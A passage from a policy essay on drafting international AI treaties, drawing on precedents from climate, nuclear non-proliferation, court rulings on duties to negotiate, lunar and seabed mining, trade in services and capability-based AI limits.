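| First review of climate commitments | First conference, 1995 | Completed; led to Kyoto |
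| Second review of climate commitments | End of 1998 | Never concluded |
| Climate conference's rules of procedure | First conference, 1995 | Never adopted in full |
| Kyoto trading rules | None | Agreed in 2001, formally adopted in 2005 |
| Kyoto compliance procedure | First meeting of Kyoto's parties | Agreed in 2001, adopted in 2005 |
| Rules for the Paris carbon-credit mechanism | First meeting of Paris's parties | Adopted in 2021 |

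The parties completed most of these tasks, some of them years late. They never finished the second review, which stalled over whether developing countries should accept commitments, or the rules of procedure, which stalled over voting. Both disputes were about who could be made to do more. The climate conference still applies draft rules without the voting provision and takes its main decisions by consensus, so its members lack the voting power that the ozone parties had from the beginning.

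### The case for an AI framework

Villalobos and Maas expect that without a shared framework, AI law could split in two. The United States and its allies might agree on safety rules for AI models that are light enough to protect their lead. China might bring states that felt excluded into a second treaty, with strong duties to share AI's benefits. A framework could cover both safety and benefit-sharing in general terms. It would also limit governments' ability to pick different negotiating partners for each issue.

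*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal. It calls for a convention to spread AI's benefits, reduce its severe global risks and make decisions about its future legitimate and effective, and it suggests nine possible protocols, including one on global safety and security. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the plan would allow development above a "tolerable" level of risk only in a joint international laboratory, and would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. These levels are qualitative, unlike a limit on training computation, so somebody would still have to decide what "tolerable" means. The parties would therefore be deferring much of the limit itself, as well as the means of checking it.

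Offering many protocols also has a drawback. Villalobos and Maas note that the regime loses coherence if states ratify different protocols, with different reservations. A government could accept a protocol that shares benefits and stay out of one that restricts development, unless the drafters made joining the first conditional on joining the second.

The main objection is that the process is slow and may never get past the framework. The ozone negotiators took thirty months to get from a framework convention to a protocol, in favourable conditions, and AI may do harm that is more immediate or harder to repair than climate change. Villalobos and Maas accept this objection and propose several remedies. The convention could list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. It could also contain detailed rules wherever states already agree, including bans on some types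 of AI. They want the convention to create an institution to verify compliance from the start or, if governments refuse, a basic system that the conference of the parties can develop without a new protocol.

Their hybrid is better than a bare framework, but its detailed part is likely to contain little. The agreement they point to is mostly a commitment in United Nations resolutions to AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and inspectors could not verify a country's compliance with a standard like "trustworthy". For bans, they cite a growing view among governments and experts, which falls short of consent by the states concerned. Immediate verification also requires a method that rivals would accept.

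The proposal to let the conference develop rules itself is more promising, because limits on computation go out of date as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable system. Scholefield and colleagues describe one treaty proposal under which the parties would review the limit at least once a year. They also describe separate research in favor of revising it as often as every couple of months. If each revision required ratification, the new limit could be obsolete before it took effect, so an AI protocol would need something like the ozone adjustment clause, but faster.

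### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI, assess its risks and give people whose rights it significantly affects a way to challenge decisions, but they have wide freedom in how they do this. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found that the negotiators knowingly gave up precision to attract more countries.

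The negotiators disagreed most over private companies. The European Commission wanted the duties to cover companies unless a state opted out. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept covering them only if a state opted in. In the final text, the duties automatically cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other private activity, each state must address the risks, but it can choose to apply the convention's own rules or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice.

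The entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows how these choices differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Companies seem to have concluded early that the treaty would impose few obligations on them. Hoxtell reports that their attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the consolidated draft came out in July 2023.

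The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments that disregard human rights could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU member states to agree, and the final text exempts national security activities, on the understanding that states conduct them consistently with international law. Villalobos and Maas add that the convention makes exceptions for national defence and for activities before a system is deployed. It therefore largely does not cover a company or defence ministry training a frontier model.

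Each party must set up its own body to supervise compliance. A conference of the parties will sit above these national bodies and can review implementation, discuss interpretation and possibly adopt protocols. The drafters left its rules of procedure until after the treaty enters into force. Hoxtell expects the states that ratify first to have the most influence over these rules, including how much governments must disclose about their own compliance. A demanding standard would make governments' reports more useful but might discourage other states from joining. Leaving the rules open is risky, given that the climate conference failed to agree on voting.

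The conference cannot begin work until the convention enters into force. According to LexBlog, that happens three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May.

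A June copy of Verdragenbank's table lists 20 signatories and no ratification besides the European Union's. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that this had not changed by 25 September. The European Union counts towards the five ratifications required but is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs four more, three of them from members. Even if all four had arrived in October 2026, the convention would not have entered into force until February 2027.

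Portfolio reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, considers the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly signals support, because its institutions have not started work. Governments gained some credit by signing. Ratifying takes more work at home and would create a forum that might gradually narrow their freedom to regulate. This fits the sceptics' prediction fairly well, though two years is too short to tell reluctance from ordinary delay. The Vienna Convention took three and a half years to enter into force.

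The more worrying difference from Vienna is that the AI convention has no companion resolution naming a first protocol and a date. Two years after Vienna, the ozone negotiators were six months from adopting cuts. The concessions in the AI convention have also achieved less than its negotiators hoped. They accepted the American position on companies so that the United States could sign. It did sign, but Hoxtell considers ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations.

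## Wording a duty to negotiate

The Council of Europe's AI convention allows for later protocols but does not oblige its parties to negotiate any. Drafters who want such an obligation must decide how much the parties will promise. The examples of wording here come from existing treaties and run from weakest to strongest.

| Wording | Example | What a state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a goal | Non-Proliferation Treaty, preamble: "Recalling the determination" of earlier parties to seek an end to nuclear tests | Nothing directly, though the goal helps to interpret the articles |
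| Endeavouring | Law of the sea convention, on pollution from land: states "shall endeavour to establish" international rules | Make a real effort |
| Undertaking to negotiate | Non-Proliferation Treaty, article VI: each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" | Hold serious talks |
| Undertaking to conclude | United Nations Charter, on forces for the Security Council: the agreements "shall be concluded" | Reach the agreement |
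| Concluding by a date with a named body | Non-Proliferation Treaty, article III: states "shall conclude agreements" with the International Atomic Energy Agency, within set time limits | Reach the agreement with that body on time |

One word can turn a firm duty into a duty to try. Under the 1982 law of the sea convention, states "shall endeavour to establish" rules on pollution from land but "shall establish" rules on pollution from seabed activities. A reader who compares the two articles will conclude that the drafters meant the first duty to be weaker. A state meets a duty to endeavour if it tries seriously, even if it fails.

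Governments argue over single verbs because the choice can determine whether a commitment is binding. In the last hours of the Paris climate talks in 2015, the United States objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets, and the final text uses "should". "Undertakes", like "shall", is binding. In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, held that a state that "undertakes" something in a treaty accepts an obligation.

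A duty to conclude an agreement is formally stronger than a duty to negotiate one, but it can fail if the states have not settled the main terms. Under the UN Charter of 1945, members were to conclude agreements on the troops they would supply to the Security Council. The permanent members could not agree on the size and composition of the forces, and no state has ever concluded such an agreement. A court could not have solved this, because there was no text for it to order states to sign.

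### What good faith requires

States are free to start or stop talks unless they have agreed to be bound by an obligation to negotiate. The International Court of Justice stated in *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), a case between Bolivia and Chile, that states with such an obligation must enter into negotiations and pursue them in good faith.

The court explained what this involves in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the seabed, and the court, by 11 votes to 6, told them to negotiate a division. It held that the talks had to be "meaningful", which they are not if a state "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification". The court also told the three countries which factors to take into account, which gave them a starting point, and they signed treaties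 less than two years later.

The 1957 arbitration between France and Spain over the waters of Lake Lanoux gives more concrete examples of bad faith. They include breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, ignoring agreed procedures and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals. A government may still bargain hard and may reject a proposal after considering it.

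The *Interim Accord* case of 2011 shows how hard it is to prove bad faith. Greece objected to its northern neighbour's use of the name Macedonia. In 1995 the two countries agreed to keep negotiating about the name, and Greece promised not to block the neighbour from international organizations if it applied under a provisional name. When Greece opposed the neighbour's entry into NATO in 2008, the neighbour sued. Greece replied that the neighbour had broken its duty to negotiate in good faith.

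The court held that failure to agree does not prove bad faith and that each side must show "reasonable regard" for the other's interests. It found that Greece had not proved its accusation. It also found, by 15 votes to 1, that Greece had broken the promise not to object. The judges could compare that promise with what Greece had done at a particular time, but to rule on bad faith they had to assess years of diplomacy. The two countries settled the name in 2018.

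This problem would be worse in talks about AI inspections. A government could reject one inspection method after another on the ground that each would expose military or commercial secrets. Some of those objections would be sincere, but a court would struggle to tell which, because the evidence would itself be secret.

### How article VI got its wording

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lists three subjects for negotiation: ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The negotiators deliberately named no particular weapon, test or stockpile, and they explained their reasons at the time.

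The United States and the Soviet Union did not at first propose an article on disarmament. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat, reports that their 1965 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as did the identical drafts they submitted in August 1967. Other states objected that they would be giving up nuclear weapons while a few countries kept theirs. American officials understood the complaint. Memoranda in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* describe a fear "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", and American negotiators wanted a more balanced treaty.

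Several governments tried to write concrete measures into the treaty. In 1965 India and Sweden proposed linking non-proliferation to security guarantees, a freeze on making nuclear weapons, a complete test ban and an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. India later asked for an article barring every country, including the nuclear powers, from making more nuclear weapons. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament measures as well as to talks. Brazil wanted only the nuclear powers to have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, but wanted all parties to share the duty on general disarmament.

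The superpowers refused to tie the treaty to other measures, arguing that the disagreements that had blocked those measures would then block this treaty too. They did not specify the disagreements, but Shaker reports that people understood them to be mainly about which measures should come first and how to verify them. The superpowers also denied that the bargain was as unequal as it looked, since they had accepted limits in the 1963 test ban without asking non-nuclear states for anything in return.

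Some American allies added that it was unreasonable to ask for more while China and France stayed out of disarmament talks. Shaker rejects this argument, because the superpowers concluded both the 1963 ban and the 1972 agreements on strategic arms without those two countries.

Mexico proposed the compromise in September 1967, when its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, suggested an article that would require negotiations without naming measures. According to Harries (2015) in *Disarmament as Politics*, Castañeda called this an "imperfect obligation" and warned that demanding specific measures from the nuclear powers would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence of a nonproliferation treaty". The superpowers included a duty to negotiate in their drafts of January 1968. Sweden then conceded that a legal duty to reach agreements was hardly feasible, and that a list of measures would do more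 harm than good. It secured smaller changes, including the words "at an early date", but failed to make a lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty.

Sweden's legal point was too broad. Article III of the same treaty obliges non-nuclear states to conclude inspection agreements, so the drafters were able to write a duty to reach agreement. This was possible because everyone knew what the inspections were for and which agency would carry them out. For disarmament, they had no agreed method and no shared wish to begin. An AI treaty could make the same distinction by requiring states to reach agreements on methods that already exist and only to negotiate on the rest.

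In the phrase "in good faith on effective measures", "good faith" governs how states negotiate and "effective measures" are the subject, but the treaty does not specify which measures count or in what order to take them. It also names no forum and does not define "early". The words "strict and effective international control" clearly apply to the proposed treaty on general disarmament, but on a plain reading they do not cover the nuclear measures. Because the duty falls on "each of the Parties", a nuclear power can say that everyone shares responsibility for the delay.

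### The 1996 opinion

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In the court's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges split seven to seven on the hardest part of the question, and the president's casting vote decided it. But all fourteen held that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, a point the Assembly had not raised. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, quotes this wording.

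The court reasoned that article VI requires the parties not only to negotiate in good faith, but also to achieve a precise result through those negotiations: nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. It also read "strict and effective international control" as applying to nuclear disarmament, although the treaty's grammar leaves this unclear.

Stephen Schwebel, the court's vice-president, voted for this conclusion but criticized it in his dissenting opinion on the rest of the case. He thought it stated the obvious if it covered only parties to the treaty, and was doubtful if it covered other states too, because nobody had argued that point before the court. Either way, he regarded it as a side remark because it did not answer the question put to the court.

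The drafting history also weighs against the court's reading. Shaker quotes Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, as saying that the article creates no duty to achieve a disarmament agreement, because nobody can predict how such negotiations will turn out. Under the rules of treaty interpretation, drafting history can confirm what a text means or clear up an ambiguity, but it does not override clear words. The ordinary meaning of "pursue" is already closer to Smith's view than to the court's. The court's reading fits the article's purpose better, however, because it would be odd if states that promised early progress were free to negotiate forever.

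Even if the court was right, disarmament depends on several governments. If one refuses every compromise, it is unclear whether the others have also broken a duty to achieve disarmament.

Advisory opinions do not bind states. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, an early appraisal, pointed out that broad agreement that disarmament should happen does not guarantee it. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) credits the opinion with more practical effect, tracing the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons to article VI and to the court's finding that no comprehensive ban yet existed. The opinion's share of the credit is hard to measure because many governments had their own reasons to want the ban, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. The court has still kept to its reading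 of article VI, citing it again in the 2018 judgment as an example of a duty to achieve a result.

### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce the duty. In April 2014 it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in general terms, so only those cases went ahead. India and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Marshall Islands based its claims against them on customary law, which arises from states' general practice.

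In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken a duty to negotiate, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The court held that a dispute exists only if the state being sued knew, or could not have failed to know, that the other state opposed its position. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The court considered this statement too general because it did not say what any particular state had done wrong. The vote was 9 to 7 in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the British case it was 8 to 8, and the president's casting vote decided the outcome.

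Dissenting judges objected that the court had invented an awareness requirement and applied it too rigidly. The court had often overlooked defects that the applicant could cure by filing again, and the two sides plainly disagreed by the time of the hearings. It is reasonable for a government to know what it is accused of before it has to answer in court, but one diplomatic note would have met that need, and the court could have accepted the disagreement at the hearings as enough.

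The Marshall Islands could in theory have sent such a note and sued again. But in February 2017, the United Kingdom changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. It now excludes claims about nuclear disarmament unless all the other nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented and are taking part in the case.

Even if drafters solve the notice problem, they will face another that Judge Peter Tomka raised. He thought that a dispute existed, but that the court could not assess one nuclear power's conduct when the others were not part of the case, because what each can achieve in negotiations depends on all of them. A court would have the same difficulty with a multilateral AI treaty that only required the parties to negotiate. It would have less difficulty if the treaty also required each state to do things it could do alone, such as submitting a proposal.

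### Bolivia's claim against Chile

Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and a peace treaty of 1904 confirmed the loss. Over the next century, Chilean leaders repeatedly said they were willing to discuss giving Bolivia access to the sea. In 2013 Bolivia asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Chile had a legal duty to negotiate sovereign access. Both countries belonged to the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty on settling disputes in the Americas, which gave the court jurisdiction.

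The International Court of Justice rejected the claim by 12 votes to 3. It held that a duty to negotiate needs the same proof as any other legal obligation, and that past negotiations, even over decades, are not enough to establish one. For an agreement to create the duty, the parties' words and the subject and conditions of their talks must show that they intended to be legally bound.

None of Bolivia's documents met this standard:

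- The minutes of a 1920 meeting recorded the Bolivian minister's own statement that the declarations created no rights or obligations.
- Notes exchanged in 1950 used different words on each side. When states make a treaty this way, the second note usually repeats the text of the first and accepts it.
- Both presidents signed a declaration in 1975 promising to "continue the dialogue" and to "search for formulas" to solve problems such as Bolivia's lack of a coast. The court considered this political language.
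- An agenda of 2006 listed the "maritime issue", but the court held that merely mentioning a subject creates no duty to negotiate about it.

Bolivia's other arguments also failed. Chile's statements expressed only a willingness to negotiate, and Bolivia had not shown that it had relied on them to its detriment. Resolutions of the Organization of American States only recommended talks. The United Nations Charter requires states to settle disputes peacefully but lets them choose the means. Finally, Bolivia argued that all these acts together created an obligation, but the court held that they did not, since none of them created one alone.

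That last step is open to criticism, because a series of statements can be good evidence of a government's intent even if no single statement proves it, and the court spent little time on this possibility. *Beyond “Good Neighborliness” in the ICJ 1 October 2018 Judgment*, on the EJIL Blog, raises a different criticism, asking whether human rights and sustainable development might require Chile to negotiate access. This would be a large extension of the law, because the court would not derive a duty to negotiate even from the Charter.

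The judgment also has a practical justification. If friendly statements could become legal duties, governments would be more careful about making them, and some would avoid talks altogether. MercoPress' *Chile cannot be forced to negotiate a Bolivian sovereign access* (2018) reports Chilean President Piñera's complaint that the lawsuit had deprived the two countries of five years of healthy relations. Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, stressed the court's remark that its decision should not keep them from talking further.

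### Writing a duty that a tribunal can apply

If two presidents announced that they would "continue their dialogue" on limits to AI, the announcement would create no duty to negotiate under the Bolivian judgment, however formal the ceremony. Drafters who want a binding duty should put "undertakes" or "shall" in a treaty article and name the subject of the talks. If they want a duty to reach agreement, they should say so. The 1996 opinion found such a duty in a text that does not state it, but neither governments that want the duty nor those wary of it can be sure whether judges would do this again.

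A breach of a duty to negotiate in good faith is easier to prove if the treaty requires specific acts that outsiders can observe. It could require each party to attend scheduled meetings, submit a written proposal for verification, and answer the other parties' proposals in writing with reasons. A state could do all of this and still negotiate insincerely, but a missed meeting or an unanswered proposal is much easier to establish than a hidden motive, and a tribunal could examine the written reasons.

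A state that wins a case may get little more than an order to negotiate again. In 1997 the International Court of Justice told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith over an unfinished dam project on the Danube, and twenty years later they still had no final settlement. Clearer wording of the duty to negotiate would not have helped them much, because a binding judgment already required them to negotiate.

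For an AI treaty, the choice of verb may matter less than whether any tribunal can hear a complaint. The International Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over a state that has not consented to it. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it, and neither the People's Republic of China nor Russia has ever given one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause sending disputes to the court, so the Marshall Islands could not proceed against most of the nuclear powers. A treaty between the United States and China would need its own clause sending disputes to the court or to arbitration.

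Both governments would probably resist giving judges power over their security policy. The 1995 accord between Greece and what is now North Macedonia let either side take disputes about the accord to the International Court of Justice, except the dispute over that country's name. An AI treaty could similarly let a tribunal decide whether a state had attended talks, made proposals and given reasons, while leaving the content of the limits to the parties. The governments would give up less control than under full jurisdiction, and the tribunal could still rule on the breaches it is best able to establish.

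## Setting the trigger, the deadline and the rule that applies in the meantime

A duty has no effect until it falls due, however firmly drafters word it. They can tie it to a date, an event, a technical finding or a request by one party. In each case, they should settle who decides that the duty has fallen due and what happens if nobody acts.

| Trigger | Example | Who decides that it has occurred | If nobody acts |
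|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Talks on trade in services, due by 2000 | Nobody needs to | The promise is plainly overdue |
| Event | Lunar mining "about to become feasible" | The parties, if enough of them want a conference | Mining has no agreed regime |
| Request by one party | Seabed mining rules, due two years after a request | The state that makes the request | The regulator may have to approve mines without finished rules |
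| Technical finding | Proposed AI limits that hold until monitoring improves | Not yet specified | The limit stays, if there is one |

A fixed date as the trigger leaves little to argue about, but drafters have to guess years ahead when the parties will be ready. A trigger based on an event or a finding can follow the problem more closely, though states may disagree about whether the condition has been met. If one state's request is enough, the majority can't ignore a subject, but that state chooses the timing.

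### The Moon Agreement

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement describes the Moon's resources as "the common heritage of mankind" and commits the parties to set up a regime for exploiting them when exploitation is "about to become feasible". The Agreement does not define feasibility. A crewed base might extract water for its own use decades before anyone could sell lunar minerals at a profit, and a state could reasonably treat either as the trigger. Companies have already signed contracts for lunar helium-3, although nobody has mined any yet.

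Article 18 of the agreement put the question of a review on the General Assembly's agenda in 1994, ten years after entry into force, and the Assembly decided to take no action. One third of the parties can also request a review conference, which must consider the promised regime, but a majority has to agree to hold it. With the present 17 parties, that means six to request it and nine to agree. The parties have never held such a conference.

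The drafters also failed to settle whether states may mine in the meantime. Some argue that mining is barred because a promise to share resources fairly would mean little if the first arrivals could take the best of them. The text better supports the opposite view. It contains no express ban, and it forbids ownership of resources "in place", which suggests that a state can own what it has removed. In 1969 the General Assembly had declared a pause on seabed mining until states agreed on a regime, so the drafters had a model for one. American negotiators said in 1979 that the agreement imposed no moratorium.

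That assurance did not persuade opponents in the United States, who told the Senate that the uncertainty alone would deter investors. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024.

Governments outside the agreement then wrote their own rules. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws between 2017 and 2021. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for space exploration. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. About 60 governments had signed by the start of 2026, including several parties to the Moon Agreement, such as Australia and Mexico.

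The United Nations committee on outer space set up a working group on space resources in 2021. The group is due to deliver an initial set of recommended principles by the end of its work plan in 2027, and its members have been discussing a draft. The principles will not be binding even if the members agree on them. States that have already licensed mining companies will also have less reason to accept a stricter regime than they would have had in 1979.

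### The two-year rule for seabed mining

The seabed regime gives individual states more power to force a decision. The 1982 law of the sea convention created the International Seabed Authority to manage minerals beyond national waters, and a 1994 agreement revised the convention's mining provisions. The Authority's 36-member Council can write rules for commercial mining when it thinks they are necessary or when mining is imminent. A state can also request the rules if one of its companies intends to apply for a mining contract, and the Council then has two years to complete them.

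If the Council misses the deadline while an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan. Lawyers disagree about whether this wording obliges the Council to approve the plan or allows it to refuse after considering it.

The Council needs consensus to adopt mining rules, so one member can block them. But if the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the Council can normally reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its interest groups. If the Council does not decide within the set period, usually 60 days, the application is approved automatically. Assuming that these voting rules also apply to provisional approval, one member could keep the mining rules from being adopted, and a large majority might still be unable to stop a mine from being approved without them.

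Nauru made its request in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without rules. The Council then set a new target of 2025, which it also missed. Meanwhile, it had declared that commercial mining should not take place without rules. "ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race", an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, calls this a basic consensus among the members. However, the declaration is a political statement and does not remove the provisional approval clause.

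The Metals Company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025. It turned instead to the United States, which has never joined the convention, so the Council did not have to decide what the clause means. The company is using an American law from 1980. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), Congress meant the law as an interim framework while governments negotiated the convention. Because the law had no end date linked to the convention, it remained available as a competing route to the same minerals.

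In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency responsible, began to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Metals Company applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, partly overlapping areas for which its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that a decision on the licence and permit was due by mid-December. The company's own *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) is more cautious. It describes the December decision as certification, an earlier step, and says the company expects the permit before it starts up its collection system in late 2027.

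The Authority's Council met from 13 to 24 July 2026 and put off the rules again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The annual assembly of the Authority's 172 members also ended without agreement. By then more than 45 states supported a moratorium, according to finanzen.at's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). Two of the company's subsidiaries have also taken the Authority to court, in what EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes as the first contentious proceedings before the law of the sea tribunal's seabed chamber.

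Nauru's request made governments take the negotiations more seriously, but for opposite reasons. If they missed the deadline, supporters of mining could hope for approval without strict rules. Opponents feared that outcome, but they also feared the finished rules, because companies could then apply under them. Greenpeace and the Center for Biological Diversity, two campaign groups quoted in an earlier finanzen.at report, called adoption of the rules an "irreversible trigger" for commercial applications. A state that wants no mining therefore has reason to withhold consensus, much as opponents of whaling had reason to keep the catch limit at zero.

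### Two deadlines for trade in services

The World Trade Organization's agreement on services came into force in January 1995 with two deadlines for further talks, one for finishing and one for starting.

Article X provides for negotiations on emergency safeguards, which would let a country temporarily restrict foreign suppliers if a sudden surge harmed its own industry. The results were to take effect within three years. Members missed that date and extended the deadline five times. The last extension, in 2004, replaced the calendar date with the end of the wider services negotiations, which are still unfinished.

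The wording contributed to the dispute. Members had promised negotiations "on the question of" safeguards, which some read as leaving open whether there should be any. Others relied on the next sentence, under which the results "shall enter into effect". Several Southeast Asian governments wanted a safeguard, while the United States and the European Union doubted that it was desirable or workable.

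A government would also have found it hard to prove a surge in foreign consultants or banks, because statistics on them are much poorer than customs counts of goods such as shoes. It was also unclear whether a foreign-owned bank with local branches belonged to the domestic industry that the safeguard should protect. Better statistics would have answered only part of the objection, since the richer members also disliked the idea of a safeguard.

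The drafters had added an interim rule for the first three years. Members normally had to wait three years before withdrawing a market-opening commitment, but Article X let them apply to do so after one year if they showed that the matter was urgent. This gave anxious governments some protection before the full safeguard was agreed.

Article XIX required a new round of talks on opening services markets to begin within five years. Members began the talks on time in early 2000 and agreed on guidelines for them in 2001. They later made them part of the Doha Round, a broader set of trade talks that they never completed.

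Members could satisfy the article XIX deadline by holding a meeting, but to meet the article X deadline they had to settle a disagreement. A deadline for starting talks is still useful because it obliges opponents to discuss the subject, but drafters should not count on it for more than that.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was better designed because it set a deadline for completing inspection agreements as well as for starting to negotiate them. Article III required states without nuclear weapons to conclude these agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The original parties had to begin negotiating within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and states that joined later had to begin by the day they joined. Each agreement had to be in force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations.

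The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, so the first parties had until 1 September to begin talks and until about the start of March 1972 to bring their agreements into force. In April 1970 the Agency's board created a committee, open to all its member states, to draft the terms that every agreement would contain, so the parties did not have to write dozens of agreements from nothing. Delegates from about 50 countries worked on the terms from June 1970 until March 1971, and the board approved them in April 1971.

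West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and that the burden of inspection would put their firms at a disadvantage against those of the nuclear powers. The committee therefore concentrated routine inspections on "strategic points" where material could be measured, and capped the amount of inspection. These countries had leverage because they had not yet ratified the treaty and could wait to see the terms.

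Finland's agreement was the first to enter into force, on 9 February 1972. Several other states, including Canada, also met the deadline, but most of the original parties missed it. In 2000 about 50 parties still had no agreement in force, and by the mid-2020s the number had fallen to three or four. Most of the late states had little or no nuclear material, so inspectors would have had almost nothing to inspect.

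North Korea was a serious exception. It joined the treaty in December 1985 and should have had an agreement by mid-1987. The Agency first sent it the wrong model text and allowed more time, but the agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. For most of this period, North Korea was running a reactor that could produce plutonium. When inspectors arrived, their samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated.

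This is still a much better record than the seabed regime's, probably because each state could conclude its own agreement with the Agency. A state that delayed did not stop Finland or Canada from accepting inspections, whereas one Council member can stop the mining rules for everybody. Both regimes named a body to do the work and set a deadline, so those features can't explain the difference.

It also helped that the Agency had inspected nuclear plants since the early 1960s, so the committee was adapting a method that already worked. The treaty's export rule helped too, because it forbids parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless inspections cover the material. A country that wanted a reactor therefore needed inspections, although one with no nuclear plans could ignore the deadline with little consequence.

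Under the interim rule, non-nuclear parties could not make or acquire nuclear weapons from the day the treaty bound them, even if no inspector had arrived. The eighteen-month period delayed only verification, so a state that missed the deadline still had no legal right to build a bomb.

### AI limits tied to a technical finding

AI companies already use triggers based on what a model can do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a developer whose model reaches a given capability must have certain protections in place or delay the model. One example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Parties can accept the rule even if they disagree about when a model will have that ability.

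They must still choose the capability and test for it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that most of the thresholds then in use came from companies, which explained little about how they had chosen them. He proposed pairing each threshold with the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. In the weapons example, the test might be whether an AI model can guide an amateur through a harmless task of similar difficulty. A test that is easier to run could then serve as a first screen, provided that failing it was strong evidence that the model would fail the hard one.

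In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a general measure in place of a list of dangerous skills. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, called a token. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

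Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent on average (geometric mean), and a score of 0.69 means about 50 per cent.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores behind Pachocki's argument. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

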